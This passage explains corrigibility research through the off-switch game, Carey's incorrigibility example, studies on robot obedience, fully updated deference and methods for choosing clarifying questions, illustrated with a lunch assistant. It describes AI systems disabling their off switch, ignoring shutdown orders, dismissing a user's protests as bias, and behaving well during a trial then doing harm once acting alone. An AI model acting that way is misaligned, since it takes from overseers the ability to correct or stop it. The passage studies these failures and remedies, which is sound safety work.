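*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

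A rational person allows the action only if it does them no harm. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

The advantage of deferring is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot free information, which never lowers the expected value of a rational choice.

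If the assistant proposes the tempting meal and waits for approval, its advantage from waiting is $1-p$. That is 0.37 at 63 percent confidence but only 0.006 at 99.4 percent, so a small cost of waiting would remove it. The risk of human error can remove it too. Suppose the woman misjudges a proposal with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $p-e$, which beats acting at once only if

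$$e<1-p$$

The assistant waits only if it expects her to be wrong less often than it is. The noisy-rationality model in the meal library assumes she chooses wrongly 25 percent of the time, so the assistant would wait at 63 percent confidence but not at 99.4 percent.

Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. The assistant's remaining 0.6 percent of doubt shows that uncertainty alone is not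 enough to prevent this.

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that a machine with information the person lacks sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, it knows what the person has observed and the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

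### Carey's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a wrong model can remove the robot's reason to defer.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot uses $2+52\theta$ and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about $\theta$.

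A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, which is less than both 2 and 54. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human can expect a loss under any strategy.

The faulty robot can have the correct prior for $\theta$ and be uncertain about it, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to defer because every value of $\theta$ it considers leads to the same decision. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure, and a bias library that omits the true human model has such a prior. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a machine that values learning may still not learn what people prefer.

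Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one, order a shutdown. This strategy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot has an incentive to take a route on which the button does not work, and if such a route is available, the expected loss returns. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to avoid or disable it.

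### When obeying beats the robot's own estimate

Always obeying has drawbacks too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or choose the action that looks best under its estimate of the reward. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct and the decisions are independent, acting on the average reward under its posterior is at least as good as obeying. It is better overall when the person sometimes gives bad orders.

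In the meal example, an assistant that served whatever the woman ordered at the counter would be right 38 percent of the time and lose 0.24 per meal on average. An assistant that knew her real preference would gain 1 per meal, but one that had settled on the wrong reward would lose 1. An assistant with the collapsed posterior would therefore do better to obey her, although it would calculate that overruling her was better. If she ordered a day ahead and chose the healthy meal 75 percent of the time, obeying would gain 0.5 per meal.

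Milli and colleagues tested wrong models in simulations with ten actions and ten features that determined the reward. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, but still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

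They also found that assuming the wrong noise level doesn't change which action looks best to a robot that picks the reward making the orders most probable, because the mistake multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor. Temptation, however, can change which action looks best.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether some reward could make it the best available action. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weighting of the features makes the middle action better than both others, so someone who orders it probably cares about a feature the robot lacks. In their simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test, and robots with the full set did as well as they had without it.

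The test would not detect the woman's temptation. With only two meals, each order is best under one of the two rewards, so every order passes. The test also misses a case from Carey, in which a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action and always performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, then does harm once it acts independently. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

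### When a protest looks like another bias

The woman could also tell the assistant that it is wrong. But the assistant needs a model of how people's statements relate to their preferences, and that model may let it dismiss her protest. In an example from a co-author of the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a machine is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that they are biased against admitting they like something so plain.

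The lunch assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it starts out 99.4 percent sure that she prefers tempting food, and she repeatedly says that she prefers healthy food. In one version of the library, people state their real preference 95 percent of the time. In the other, an equally likely possibility is that she feels guilty and says "healthy" 95 percent of the time whatever she prefers. The assistant treats each statement as independent once it has assumed a model and a preference:

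| Protests | Probability she prefers healthy food, frank answers only | Probability she prefers healthy food, guilt also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 98% | 1.2% |

If the library contains only models of frank people, three protests are enough to correct the assistant. If it also contains a guilt model, the protests mostly persuade the assistant that she feels guilty, raising that model's probability from 50 to over 99 percent. Further protests make almost no difference, because they are as likely under guilt as under a real preference for healthy food.

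An assistant that started only 63 percent sure, with the same guilt model in its library, would change the meal after three protests. The protests would raise the probability that she prefers healthy food from 37 to about 54 percent.

A commenter on the ice cream example suggests more flexible models, SafeBayes or a larger set of candidate models, but none of these is a dependable remedy here. Flexible models and SafeBayes still favour whatever best predicts her behaviour, and adding the guilt model to the set made her protests ineffective. A rule that a clear refusal always stops the assistant would work without the assistant having to interpret the refusal, much like Carey's shutdown module. But it would also let her refuse healthy meals at the counter in moments of temptation.

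### Fully updated deference

Even without a guilt model, the assistant's reason to defer would weaken as it learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others call this the problem of "fully updated deference". An assistant that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, because it can learn from their corrections. But it may be able to get the same information by observing them and asking questions while it stays switched on. When it expects to learn nothing more that is useful, it will act on its best estimate. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

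*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows how this can happen in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. Another action, which the robot has not yet proposed, is worth 1, so the robot ignores the order and proposes that action in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this particular problem. A person who says "shut down" when they could have said "wait" is telling the robot that none of its other actions is worth trying either. The solution assumes that the person uses the two answers correctly and that the robot believes they do.

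*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. Russell argues that the machine would start with a weak prior, update gradually, and act cautiously or ask permission while unsure. He says it could become certain of a terrible reward only if its prior assigned the true one zero probability. Even then, he adds, a machine pursuing a reward 0.1 percent different from the true one would probably serve people far better than their own unaided efforts.

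Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops learning when more evidence is not worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. The lunch assistant, for example, stops at 97.5 percent confidence. He expects that, with any learning rule people now know how to state, the machine's estimate at that point would still be far from what people value.

In the report of the exchange, the main disagreement is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The meal example shows that it could, even with a reasonable prior that gives the true reward a probability of 50 percent and a library that excludes only the true human model. The assistant also settles on the reverse of the true reward, so Russell's point about a 0.1 percent error does not apply.

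Russell's case is stronger when the library includes the true human model and the data can identify it. In that case, the machine stops deferring because it has learned the right reward, which does little harm. A commenter in *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* does not find the argument about updated deference very compelling, but accepts that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is more to learn about it.

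In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, another of the researchers behind the off-switch game, said that learning uncertain rewards from human feedback had not solved the problem. Dragan argued that developers should give models an incentive to ask for oversight of consequential decisions. The lunch assistant could similarly ask about one meal in 20 regardless of its confidence, at an average cost of 0.0025 per meal. But this would help only if it took its user's answers at face value.

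### Choosing what to ask

Recent methods aim to make the assistant's questions more useful. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot arm whose teacher demonstrates some features of a task well and neglects others. For example, someone carrying coffee might consistently avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to their own body. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. It then shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pair expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

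In simulations, this earned 13 percent more reward on average after five questions than a standard method that kept the original estimates. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding the poor estimates and telling people which feature to consider each improved the rewards, and doing both worked best.

Discarding a misleading estimate could help the lunch assistant. If it went back to even odds on her preference, it would value an answer at 1 and ask. But it would first have to recognise that her lunches were poor evidence of what she wants. Merker and colleagues detect neglected features partly by how much those features vary across demonstrations. A strong, steady temptation would make her choices vary little, so a similar test might treat them as good evidence.

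Merker and colleagues did not test whether their method works with a wrong human model. Their simulated people answered according to the same kind of noisily rational model that the robot assumed. In the study with real people, they gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. They acknowledge that mistakes in this list carry over into the robot's beliefs about the reward.

Another approach is to ask only when the answer should improve the result enough to justify the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a September 2026 paper, tests this on ambiguous questions and household planning. In the household task, the method satisfied people's preferences 13 to 15 percent better than an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many. The method uses the same kind of calculation as the meal example, so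 it could also lead an overconfident assistant to ask too little. In the same paper, ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains and evaluates an assistant using information that the user left out of a request, but hides that information from the assistant. The assistant's questions can then be judged by what was missing from the request rather than by the assistant's own confidence. This method would correct a bias in people's answers only if the hidden information records what they really want.

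Better questions cannot make up for a reward model that is too simple. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while still getting more than 10 percent of preferences wrong, but a more flexible model kept improving.

Choosing which questions to ask can even make a bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for language models that stand in for human judges. Their errors may cancel out over a representative set of comparisons but not over the comparisons a system selects. The same could happen with the woman's answers. Suppose guilt makes her overstate her liking for healthy food in the morning, and temptation makes her understate it at lunchtime. Questions spread over the day might balance the two errors, but an assistant that asked only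 at lunchtime would hear only the understatements.
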